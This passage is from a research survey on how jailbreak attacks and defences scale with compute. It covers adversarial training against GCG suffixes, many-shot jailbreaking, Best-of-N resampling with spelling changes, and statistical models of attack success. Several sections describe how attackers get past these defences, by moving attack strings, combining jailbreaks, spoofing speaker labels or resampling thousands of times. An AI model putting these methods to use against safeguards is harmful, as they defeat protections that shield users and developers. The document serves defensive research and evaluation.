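Developers can't train on attacks that don't exist yet, so the team also tested whether robustness to one attack protects against others. Training on GCG of up to 64 steps protected models of all sizes against GCG of 128 steps. It also protected them against BEAST, the weaker method, roughly in proportion to how robust they had become against GCG. Model size did not affect how well the protection transferred.

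Training on RandomToken, a weak attack, cut the success rate of GCG, a strong one, from above 95% to below 75% on small Pythia models. Larger models, which were more robust to begin with, gained little. Howe and colleagues had reported the opposite in earlier experiments, where only the larger models benefited. They speculated then that the larger models had learned an abstract defence, such as ignoring a suspicious ending. The 2025 explanation is that a simple lesson of this kind helps a small model that almost always fails but adds little for a larger one. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact, and the reversal is a good reason not to rely much on either.

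Large models had the clearest advantage when the attack string was inserted 90% of the way through the input, rather than at the end, where it had been during training. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while some smaller ones improved more slowly with each round of training or stopped improving. This difference in slope, and perhaps in limit, doesn't appear when the string stays at the end. It also depends on the task, as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model withstood the moved string on Spam but not on Harmless.

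Adversarial training with the string at the end of the input did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put it at the beginning. The team ran this test only once per model because the attack requires a lot of compute. Still, moving the string is a small change for an attacker, and it undid most of the defence.

### When both sides spend more

The study's central result puts attack and defence on one chart. Let D be the compute that the defender spends on adversarial training, and A the compute that an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate on a single input. On logarithmic axes each model gives roughly a line:

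A = k·D^s

The slope s measures how much the attacker's resources must grow to keep the same success rate as the defender's resources grow. It differs from the slope a in the previous fit, which described how success rises when the attacker uses more resources against a fixed model. If s is 1, the attacker must double its resources when the defender does. If s is below 1, the attacker needs less than double, so an attacker that also doubles its resources succeeds more often.

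s was below 1 for every model size studied. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* plots the lines but does not list their slopes, so an illustration has to use an invented value.

Suppose s is 0.5. When the defender doubles D, the attacker needs 1.41 times as much compute to maintain a 2% success rate. An attacker who also doubles their compute then has 1.41 times what they need. If a is also 0.5 and stays there, their success rate rises to only about 2.4%. But after ten doublings on each side, the defender has increased D about a thousandfold, yet the attacker has 32 times the compute required and succeeds about 10% of the time.

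A slope below 1 shows which way the balance between attacker and defender moves as both use more compute, but not whether attacking takes less compute than defending. The defender trains the model once, and it may then handle millions of inputs, whereas A is the compute needed to attack one input. The slope was lower still against attacks that differ from those used in training, such as GCG with the string moved inwards.

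The results so far are for a fixed model size. When Howe and colleagues moved to larger models, the whole line shifted up and to the left, so an attacker needed more compute to attack a model defended with the same amount of compute. They argue that this shift determines the long-run balance between attack and defence. If it continues, sufficiently large models would take more compute to attack than to defend, even though s is below 1 for each model.

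How far must the line move? Keep s at 0.5, and suppose that models of all sizes need the same number of attack steps after the same number of training rounds. Both a step and a round cost in proportion to model size N, so

A/N = c·(D/N)^0.5

which means A = c·N^0.5·D^0.5. A model ten times as large then has a line about 3.2 times as high, simply because it is more expensive to run. If the defender's budget grows in proportion to N, so does the attacker's cost: ten times the model, ten times the defence, ten times the attack. Neither side gains. For the defender to pull ahead, c has to rise with size, which means that larger models must need more attack steps and not merely dearer ones.

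Pythia's head start suggests that c does often rise, but the head start appeared on some tasks and not others, and was hard to see for Qwen2.5. Because the slope favours the attacker at each model size, defenders have to hope that the constant keeps improving as models grow.

An attacker might also avoid the compute needed to run the larger model by optimising the attack on a different one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on one model and used them against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The strings worked on 15% of requests within ten steps. That rate is low, and Qwen3 had not had the kind of adversarial training described here, but it is well above 2%.

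The defender could also improve. GCG uses a lot of compute to find training examples because it runs the model over a hundred times for each step. Methods that perturb the model's internal signals instead of its text find them with less compute. Howe and colleagues think such a method could change s in the defender's favour. A search that reduced compute by the same factor at every level of training would raise only k. To raise s, it would have to save proportionally more as training goes on and useful examples become harder to find.

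### The cost of defence as models grow

Howe and colleagues released the data from their training runs, and Canale used them in 2026 to estimate the correction cost for Pythia classifiers. Canale publicly registered the method and analysis code before looking at any outcome. Preregistration matters when there are only a few model sizes, because small choices about targets and exclusions can change a fitted exponent.

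The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% under 128 steps of GCG. A model counted as reaching it only if the rate stayed below 10% at the next checkpoint the team had tested and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs remained within 2 points of where it started. The compute needed to reach the target was all the compute used for adversarial training up to that point, including the search for attacked examples. Because the team had tested models only every few rounds, each total is known only as a range, and Canale fitted the power law to these ranges.

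The main analysis covers Spam and eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs at each size. All 16 runs reached the target. The defence compute they needed grew as

B(N) ∝ N^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large needs about 4 times as much compute to defend, but only about 40% as many training examples. This one exponent explains how larger models can be better at learning from examples and yet more expensive to train.

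Because the exponent is below 1 and pretraining compute in the Pythia family is proportional to N, compute for the defence shrinks as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The estimate also quantifies the shift that Howe and colleagues saw between model sizes, though at 10% attack success instead of 2%. On a model ten times as large, a 128-step attack takes ten times as much compute, but the training that holds its success rate to 10% takes only 4 times as much. As models grow, attack compute therefore rises as defence compute to the power 1/0.60, or about 1.7. For a single model, the corresponding exponent is s, which is below 1. In these data, training the same classifier for longer raises the defender's compute proportionally faster than the attacker's, while building a larger classifier and then training it raises the attacker's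 faster, provided that the attacker has to work on the large model itself.

The weak point is that the training recipe changed with model size. To spend similar amounts of compute on every model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. The attack increased from 8 steps to 64 over the whole run, so small models trained against weak attacks for many rounds before training against strong ones. This probably overstated the compute needed to defend small models, which would make that compute appear to grow too slowly with model size. The true exponent could therefore be higher than 0.60.

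Canale tried to check this with the four smallest model sizes, which all had the same number of rounds. The exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which rules out very little. Canale's own training experiments, on sycophancy, false answers and planted backdoors, avoid the problem by using the same recipe at every size.

Other choices mattered less. Changing the target to 5% or 20%, testing with a weaker attack, or counting parameters differently gave exponents between 0.45 and 0.61. Leaving out any one model size gave 0.55 to 0.66. The exponent may be higher among the larger models, though the evidence fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). This would matter for extrapolation, since the largest model in the fit is less than a quarter the size of the largest Pythia and far smaller than the models companies deploy.

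The other tasks point the same way:

| Task | Model sizes | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| IMDB | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| WordLength | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

Canale counted a task as needing relatively fewer resources with scale only if the upper end of the exponent's interval stayed below 0.9, with intervals widened to allow for eight separate analyses. Spam passed narrowly, with an upper end of 0.89. WordLength's upper end was 0.93, so Canale left it undetermined.

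The remaining four analyses covered the same tasks after training on RandomToken. None of these models, at any size, got GCG's success rate down to 10%. The lowest rates ranged from 15% to 35%. Some runs lasted as many as 250 rounds, which gave those models ample training on the weak attack. The correction cost may be very large or infinite, and no exponent can be fitted to it.

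## Refusal training against many-shot attacks

In a many-shot attack, the attacker puts example dialogues before the real request, and the number of dialogues measures the attacker's effort. The attack became practical when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured, mainly on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, how the attack's success changes with the number of examples in the prompt, and how refusal training affects that relationship. On harmful questions about deception, the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 8 examples, 18% with 32 and 73% with 205, the most they tried. When asked to answer yes or no to statements typical of a psychopath, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave the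 psychopathic answer almost every time once the prompt was long enough.

### The power law for harmful replies

Success rates are hard to fit with a curve because they stay near zero until the attack is already strong. Anil and colleagues therefore used the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful reply, which they could measure even when it was tiny. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, so that a certain reply scores 0, a reply with a chance of one in a thousand scores 6.9, and one with a chance of one in a million scores 13.8. Averaged over many questions, the score after n examples follows

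−log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−a) + K

A high score means that the harmful reply is unlikely, so a higher constant is safer. C is the part of the score that examples can wear away, as it stands after the first one. The slope a is the speed at which the model learns the harmful behaviour from the prompt. K is the limit that the score approaches in an endless prompt. (One figure caption in the paper describes safety training as lowering the intercept. In the equation, training that makes harmful replies less likely raises it.)

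If K is zero, the probability of the harmful reply approaches 1 as the prompt grows. A positive K keeps it below 1, but the model may still be unsafe. A harmful answer several sentences long can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the score covers only one of them. On the harmful questions, scores stayed between roughly 400 and 560 as the number of examples increased from 1 to 64, while the attack's success rate rose from below 1% to between 14% and 37%, depending on the topic. For one-word answers, where wording hardly matters, the scores fell close to zero.

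Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, attacked Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that success depended more on the prompt's total length than on the number of examples or how harmful they were. In many tests, success rose, fell and then rose again as the prompt grew, which no single power law can describe. However, they measured success rates and usually opened the prompt with a jailbreak instruction, so their curves are not a direct test of the power law.

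### What training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the fitted curve through ordinary safety training, first supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and then reinforcement learning. C rose in both cases, so a harmful reply to a short prompt became much less likely. The slope a did not fall, and K did not shift noticeably. They also checked whether reinforcement learning had merely changed how evenly the model spreads probability over possible replies. Adjusting this evenness directly moved the curve far less than the training had.

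They then trained the model specifically against the attack. For the supervised version, they built prompts with 1 to 10 examples, in which the questions and answers could each be harmless or harmful, and paired each prompt with a harmless final reply. They trained on up to about a billion tokens and tested the model with as many as 30 examples. The training again raised C and left a largely unchanged.

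The reinforcement-learning version used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot attacks of up to 10 examples. A separate model scored the replies and penalised harmful ones. The result was the same, even when these attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts.

The slope did flatten in one case, when the examples in the prompt showed good behaviour. The supervised model no longer gained anything from them because it already gave the good answer without them. Examples of bad behaviour still made a bad answer more likely at about the same rate as before.

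### How far a larger constant goes

Multiplying C by k multiplies the number of examples needed by k^(1/a). If a is 0.25 (an invented value), doubling C makes the required attack 16 times as long. If training keeps multiplying C by the same factor, the required length grows exponentially.

Raising C may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. The longest attacks on the harmful questions held 205 examples in nearly 70,000 tokens, so a million-token window would hold about 2,900. Suppose an attack works with 128 examples and a is 0.25. Training would have to multiply C by only 2.2 for the attack to need more examples than a million-token window can hold, and by 3.9 for a ten-million-token window. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for deployed models that limit prompt length.

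They object that attackers can lower C again by combining methods. When they added a second, unrelated jailbreak to the many-shot prompt, one that sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse, harmful replies became more likely at every prompt length. In the example above, a combination that halved C would cut the number of examples needed from 2,900 to about 180, which fits easily in the context window. Adding an optimised string of the GCG type instead, the kind used against the text classifiers, helped the attack greatly when the prompt had no examples but much less when the prompt was long.

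Swapping, translating or replacing the labels that mark who is speaking also changed the constant substantially but left the slope nearly the same. The attack seemed to become more effective, and the team suggests that the safety training had covered the usual labels better than the unusual ones.

They concluded that a higher constant C with an unchanged exponent would "only temporarily delay" the point at which these attacks start to work. How long the delay lasts depends on how quickly context windows grow and how often attackers find ways to lower C.

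### Why the slope is hard to remove

Learning from examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning, is one of the most useful things language models do. A user can show a model a few invoices converted into the right format and have it convert the rest. Anil and colleagues tested the model from which Claude 2.0 was made on six sets of ordinary questions, covering logic, trivia and common sense. As the number of examples grew, the scores for correct answers followed power laws of the same form. Similar curves have since appeared outside text. In one experiment in *Video models are in-context learners* (2026), each doubling of the number of examples cut a video model's error by about 6 percent, an exponent of about 0.09.

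A simplified model in the 2024 paper shows how such a law could arise. In it, one component of the network averages a signal from each of n randomly chosen examples and passes the average to the rest of the network. The average differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. This difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its direct effect on the answer cancels out over many prompts. The remaining effect depends on the square of the difference, which shrinks as 1/n. The network's answers therefore approach a limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, whether the examples show translation or insults. The team did not test whether real models work this way.

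If a model uses the same mechanism to learn harmful and harmless tasks from examples in its prompt, training that flattened the slope for harmful tasks could also make it worse at learning harmless ones. Developers would have to teach it to learn from some examples and ignore others.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the prompt, so they had steeper slopes and attacks needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of success. A steeper slope also reduces the benefit of a higher constant.

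This pattern may not hold for every task. In an older family of models, Anil and colleagues fit the results for ordinary question answering and school mathematics with one exponent for all model sizes, so only the limit changed with size. The same formula did not fit the results for the psychopathy questions.

### Priors and evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offered an explanation of what training changes and what it leaves alone. They treat in-context learning as a choice between hypotheses about the text. In a many-shot attack, the text might come from a harmful assistant or a safe one. Let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the prior probabilities of these two hypotheses, before any examples. Let P₊ be the probability of a typical attack example if the assistant is harmful, and P₋ its probability if the assistant is safe. By Bayes' theorem,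 each example multiplies the odds of the harmful hypothesis by P₊/P₋. Since real examples carry more or less information, they add an efficiency factor e:

odds after n examples = (ρ₊/ρ₋)·(P₊/P₋)^(e·n)

The predicted chance of another harmful reply is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by these odds. The prior corresponds to the constant, and the other terms set the speed of learning. Refusal training could lower the prior, slow the learning, or do both.

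Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the released chat version, which had received instruction and safety training. This training lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still raised the probability of the harmful hypothesis close to 1. They concluded that the training had changed the prior and left the ability to learn the behaviour intact, which agrees with the finding on Claude.

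Arora and colleagues' experiments on very small models suggest that the amount of fine-tuning matters. They taught the models five artificial languages and then fine-tuned them on just one. A little fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, and examples in the prompt could bring the other languages back. More fine-tuning also removed some of the models' knowledge of the other languages, and larger models needed more of it before examples stopped bringing those languages back. A second method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, had effects beyond the prior but also damaged the language it was meant to favour. Arora and colleagues suggest that real safety training may change only the prior because developers use so little compute for it compared with pretraining.

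Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a related law in which each further example counts for less:

log odds after n examples = b + γ·n^(1−α)

In this law, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is the rate at which new examples lose value. They changed b by adding a fixed vector to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This moved the curve sideways, and the law's predictions of how many examples it would take for the model to switch to the unwanted persona had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. The experiment thus shows the effect of changing only the constant, by an amount they controlled.

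The three laws disagree about how much a lower prior is worth. Suppose that training makes a harmful reply a thousand times less likely at the start, so that its chance falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. Its negative logarithm doubles. The attacker then needs this many times as many examples to make the reply more likely than not:

| Law | Factor | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, with K = 0 | 2^(1/a) | 16 if a = 0.25 |
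| Bigelow and colleagues | 2^(1/(1−α)) | 4 if α = 0.5 |
| Arora and colleagues | 2 | 2 |

The values of a and α are invented, but the differences are large enough to matter for anyone who relies on limiting prompt length. We can't tell from existing data which law is right. When Arora and colleagues fitted several laws to seven chat models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were almost equal, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Their own law was best at predicting results on long prompts from results on short ones, but they tested this on the small artificial models.

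### Attempts to flatten the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) is the most direct challenge. Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on about 4,000 prompts. Some were many-shot attacks, with 8 to 65 examples, followed by a proper refusal or a polite reply. Others were normal conversations and number puzzles, included so that the model would keep its ability to learn from examples.

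Half of the attacks used the model's real markers for who is speaking. The other half used imitations, because a company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from a user's text, forcing attackers to invent their own. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this stripping as a defence, alone and together with the fine-tuning.

They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the score. The table gives the change in that logarithm each time the number of examples doubles. Extra examples strengthen the attack if this number is negative and weaken it if the number is positive.

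| Test set | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second set | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third set | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning removed the attacker's gain on three of the four sets and left a gentle slope on the first. The replies also improved. Given 48 examples of insulting behaviour, the original model answered politely 3 or 4 percent of the time, depending on the judge, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 97 percent of the time.

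On the one task that tested it, the model learned from harmless examples as well as before. The task was to work out an unstated rule for labelling strings of digits. The slopes for harmful and harmless examples are therefore easier to separate than the 2024 results suggested. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, though judges preferred the original model's style in ordinary conversation.

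Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the disagreement between the two studies to the imitation markers. They report that without the markers in the training data, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The studies also differed in prompt length. The 2024 team trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested on up to 48, which is within the range they had trained on. Their flat slopes therefore don't show what happens in prompts longer than those used in training.

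They estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on the first set of harmful questions at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models with 128,000 tokens, four times the estimated length. The estimate is also very rough because it assumes that the model fails once its score drops to a certain level. The original model with stripped markers scored below that level and still replied appropriately 99 percent of the time. If failure began only at this lower score, the same line would put it beyond 10,000 examples.

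The straight-line fit also has no K, so a higher limit would look like a flatter slope over so short a range. Either change would help the defender, but they would lead to different results in long prompts.

Research on another kind of attack gives some hope that training on short attacks can protect against longer ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied GCG-type optimised strings. For a simplified Transformer, they proved a bound on the error under attack that depends on √M_test/M_train, where M_test and M_train are the attack lengths in testing and training. In five real models, attack success rates rose with the same ratio. Training on 20-token strings cut the success rate of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30 percent.

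If this rule held for many-shot attacks, a hundredfold longer attack would require only tenfold longer training examples, but the defender would still have to keep lengthening them. The 2024 results provide no evidence that the rule holds for these attacks, since training on 10 examples left the slope unchanged in tests on only 30.

The original finding still holds for ordinary safety training on the Claude 2.0 models and for the first attempts to train against the attack. It no longer supports the broader claim that fine-tuning can only move the constant. The evidence for a flatter slope comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and prompts of at most 48 examples. A convincing reversal would need tests on several model sizes, since the 2024 study found the steepest slopes in larger models, and on prompts many times longer than those in training.

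### Text placed after the attack

Some of the largest reductions came from changing the prompt without training the model. Anil and colleagues put a warning before and after the incoming text, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be an attempt to trick it. With 205 examples in the attack, the success rate fell from 61% to 2%, and it stayed low at every length they tried from 8 examples upwards. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the attack reduced the success rate only to 54%. They did not measure whether the warning made the model less useful.

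In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a single example of a refusal to prompts for Llama 3.1 and found that its position mattered a great deal. The attack succeeded 58% of the time when the example came first, 42.5% when it was in the middle, and 4.2% when it came after the attacker's request. This would explain why 20 refusals at the front did so little to protect Claude.

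They then varied the length of the attack from 32 to 256 examples on four models. Without the added refusal, the attack's success rate generally rose with length, reaching 63.5% on Llama 3.1 and 39.5% on Qwen2.5, but only 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. With the added refusal, the success rate stayed at or below about 4% on all four models and did not rise with length. Llama 3.1 refused about as many harmless requests as before, going from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test.

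Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In their measurements, each added example moved the model's internal signals for the same harmful question a little further from the region linked to refusal, and they argue that a refusal at the end moves them back towards that region. Flat success rates are consistent with a smaller slope or a higher limit. But success rates of 4 percent or less are too coarse to show whether harmful replies are slowly becoming more likely, which is why the 2024 team measured probabilities. The tests also included no attacks designed to get round the added text, and the defence works only where the developer controls the prompt.

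For some deployed models, the slope can no longer be measured this way. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that prompts with 256 harmful examples had a success rate of zero against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's filters blocked them before the model could answer.

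## Repeated attempts and what sets their slope

Each added example in a many-shot attack changes how the model responds. Repeated sampling doesn't, so extra attempts help the attacker only because the model's replies are partly random. A request that the model nearly always refuses may still get through once in a thousand tries.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how quickly these chances add up. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and made small random changes to the spelling and capitalization before each attempt. They repeated each request until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without these changes. The attack success rate was 41% with up to 100 altered attempts per request and 78% with up to 10,000.

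For most models the results fit

−log(attack success rate) = a·N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts per request. Once the success rate is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that no attempt has yet broken. The defender therefore wants a large a and a small b.

Hughes and colleagues described the slope b as consistent across many models and the intercept as varying significantly. That contrast looks weaker in the fitted values, which appear in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the fits, and values above 10,000 are extrapolations.

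| Model | a | b | Attempts for 50% success | Attempts for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.448 | 20 | 6,600 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.492 | 29 | 5,800 |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 67 | 49,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 170 | 710,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 | 1,400 | 7 million |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 5,500 | 140 million |

The slopes differ by a factor of almost two, which matters more at high success rates. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same constant, but GPT-4o takes 2.3 times as many attempts to reach a 50% success rate and 8.4 times as many to reach 95%.

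### Where the power law comes from

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. When p is 1 in 100, the chance of no success is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual requests in the 2024 data behave this way, even though the average over all requests follows a power law.

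The power law comes from the mix of easy and hard requests. After N attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all the requests with p well above 1/N and hardly any of those with p well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks in proportion to (1/N)^b, the average failure rate does too.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with slope b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, a power law also implies a density of this shape near zero. Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 give a slope of exactly 1. If all the probabilities are equal, or if the spread starts above zero, the average falls exponentially. All the slopes in the table are below 1, which means requests are concentrated near p = 0.

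Suppose two sets of requests both have an average success probability of 5.3% per attempt. In the even set, every request has that probability. In the long-tailed set, half the requests have a probability of 1 in 10, a quarter 1 in 100, an eighth 1 in 1,000, and so on.

| Attempts per request | Even set, share unbroken | Long-tailed set, share unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 58% | 65% |
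| 100 | 0.4% | 33% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 8% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two sets. In the long-tailed set, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually halves the share of requests still unbroken, so b is about 0.30, close to the value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The slope also depends on the attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. A language model trained to write attacks did better than random spelling changes with one attempt but worse with 15. After 1,000 attempts the success rates were 75% and 93%. Feng and colleagues describe the spread of probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. The slope is α, and the constant depends on both. (They remark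 that a small α means fast-growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

Hughes and colleagues found a steeper slope when they varied the spelling than when they resubmitted the same text. On the three text models they plotted, 500 varied attempts had at least 3.5 times the success rate of 500 identical ones.

The slope also depends on the test set. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings for different models mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Some requests take many attempts on almost any model, which may be part of the reason the slopes look alike.

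### What a safety method can change

A method that divides every probability by ten changes only the constant, and the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts whatever the slope. In the long-tailed set, this raises the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 attempts from 8% to 16%. In general, dividing every probability by k multiplies the attempts needed by k and the constant a by k^b.

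As with many-shot attacks, combining attack methods can undo such a gain. When Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot prompt in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate dropped from about 6,000 to 274.

To flatten the slope, a method has to reduce small probabilities by a larger factor than big ones. Squaring every probability would do this. It turns 1 in 10 into 1 in 100, and 1 in 1,000 into 1 in a million. In the example, squaring halves the slope and leaves 34% of requests unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

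Developers who fix only the failures they find in short tests are likely to improve mainly the requests that are easiest to break. Suppose they lower the per-attempt success rate for the easiest half of the long-tailed set from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The share of requests still unbroken after 100 attempts rises from 33% to 78%, but the share after 10,000 attempts stays at 8%.

If 5% of requests have exactly zero probability of succeeding, the success rate never exceeds 95%, however many attempts are made. Training alone is unlikely to reduce a probability to exactly zero, because a model that samples from its full range of possible replies gives every reply some probability, however small. Testing can't easily confirm a zero probability either, since 10,000 attempts will usually not distinguish it from one in a million.

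Developers can remove most of the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token. Resubmitting the same text 500 times then gained the attacker very little. Varying the spelling between attempts avoided this limit. With up to 10,000 varied attempts, success rates on text models were 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at the normal temperature.

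Scoring methods can also create apparent limits. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at high N because the attack stopped trying a request as soon as an automated judge reported a success. People later checked these replies and rejected some of them, so those requests counted as unbroken even though the attack had stopped trying them.

### Finite test sets and the trap model

The attack's failure rate on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke the model on all 159 requests within 10,000 attempts, so no request had a per-attempt success probability close enough to zero to form a tail. A power law is therefore fairly good for a defender, because without the tail the model's remaining resistance shrinks exponentially with more attempts.

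However, a test of only 159 requests could miss a tail that the model does have. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studies this problem using a trap model from the physics of glass. A particle stays in a trap until a random jolt lifts it over a barrier, and the chance of escape falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Here each request has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E).

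Biroli found that the barriers roughly follow a bell curve, so very hard requests become rare faster than they would under a power law. As a result, no single slope describes the whole curve. The slope rises slowly, roughly in proportion to log N, and over a narrow range of N the curve can easily be mistaken for a straight line.

In the main test, Biroli tried each of 400 harmful requests 10,000 times on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model instead of changing the spelling. The measured slope rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. When extrapolated from 100 variations of each request, the trap model's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 for the Beta distribution.

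At around a thousand attempts, the measured curve fell below the prediction and became exponential, with a local slope of about 100. Biroli attributes this to the finite size of the test set. Once the number of attempts, N, is well above one divided by the success probability of the hardest request in the set, that request accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures. The average failure rate then falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. Consistent with this explanation, smaller random subsets of the 400 requests departed from the predicted curve after fewer attempts.

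In the long-tailed example, a small test set can be misleading. A test with seven requests might contain four with a 1 in 10 chance of being broken per attempt, two with a 1 in 100 chance and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. After 10,000 attempts, an average of 0.0006% of these requests would still be unbroken, compared with 8% of the full population. A test with 63 requests in the same proportions would follow the full population until about a million attempts.

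The judge also matters. When people checked the replies that Biroli's main judge had marked as harmful on this model, they agreed with only 14% of its verdicts, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The slope drifted under both judges, but with the stricter one the trap model's crossover is at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the experiment.

### From polynomial to exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack can cause a real crossover. In their formula, the average failure rate after many attempts is approximately

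C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

Here ν is the slope of the power-law part, which they call polynomial, and μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the exponential part takes over after about 1/μ attempts. With a minimum chance of 1 in 1,000, the exponential part lowers the failure rate by 10% after 100 attempts and by more than 99.99% after 10,000.

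The strength of the attack relative to a model's safety training determines which regime the model is in. Halder and colleagues attacked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by adding optimised text to each request, using GCG or AutoDAN, another automated method. The model's line was nearly straight without this text and bent sharply downwards with it. For a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the line stayed nearly straight even under attack.

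They explain the difference with a simplified model from statistical physics, in which possible replies form clusters, some safe and some unsafe. A weak attack makes the unsafe clusters slightly more likely but leaves some requests almost perfectly safe. A strong attack gives every request a minimum chance of success, which removes the almost perfectly safe requests that had been slowing the attacker down.

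Biroli disputes this reading and regards the reported crossover as consistent with a finite test set. Strengthening the attack would make it hard to tell the two explanations apart, because it also raises the success probability of the hardest request in a finite set, so both predict an earlier bend. Adding more requests would be a better test. If there is a real minimum chance of success, the bend stays near the same number of attempts, but if the set was too small, the bend comes after more attempts. It did move this way in Biroli's subsets, but those results used random noise on a different model, so they don't settle what happens under optimised attacks.

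The choice of formula can also determine whether attack success appears to have a limit. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* relates success to the attacker's compute with a saturating exponential, which can level off below 100%. The power law in N always approaches 100% as N grows.

### Whether training changes the tail

In the trap model, training that raises all the barriers by the same amount changes the constant, while training that spreads them further apart flattens the slope. Biroli fitted the trap model to the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The average barrier was 0.72 in the base version and 4.40 in the chat version, so the success probability of a typical request fell from about 49% to 1.2%. The spread was also wider in the chat version, at 1.76 compared with 0.32 in the base version.

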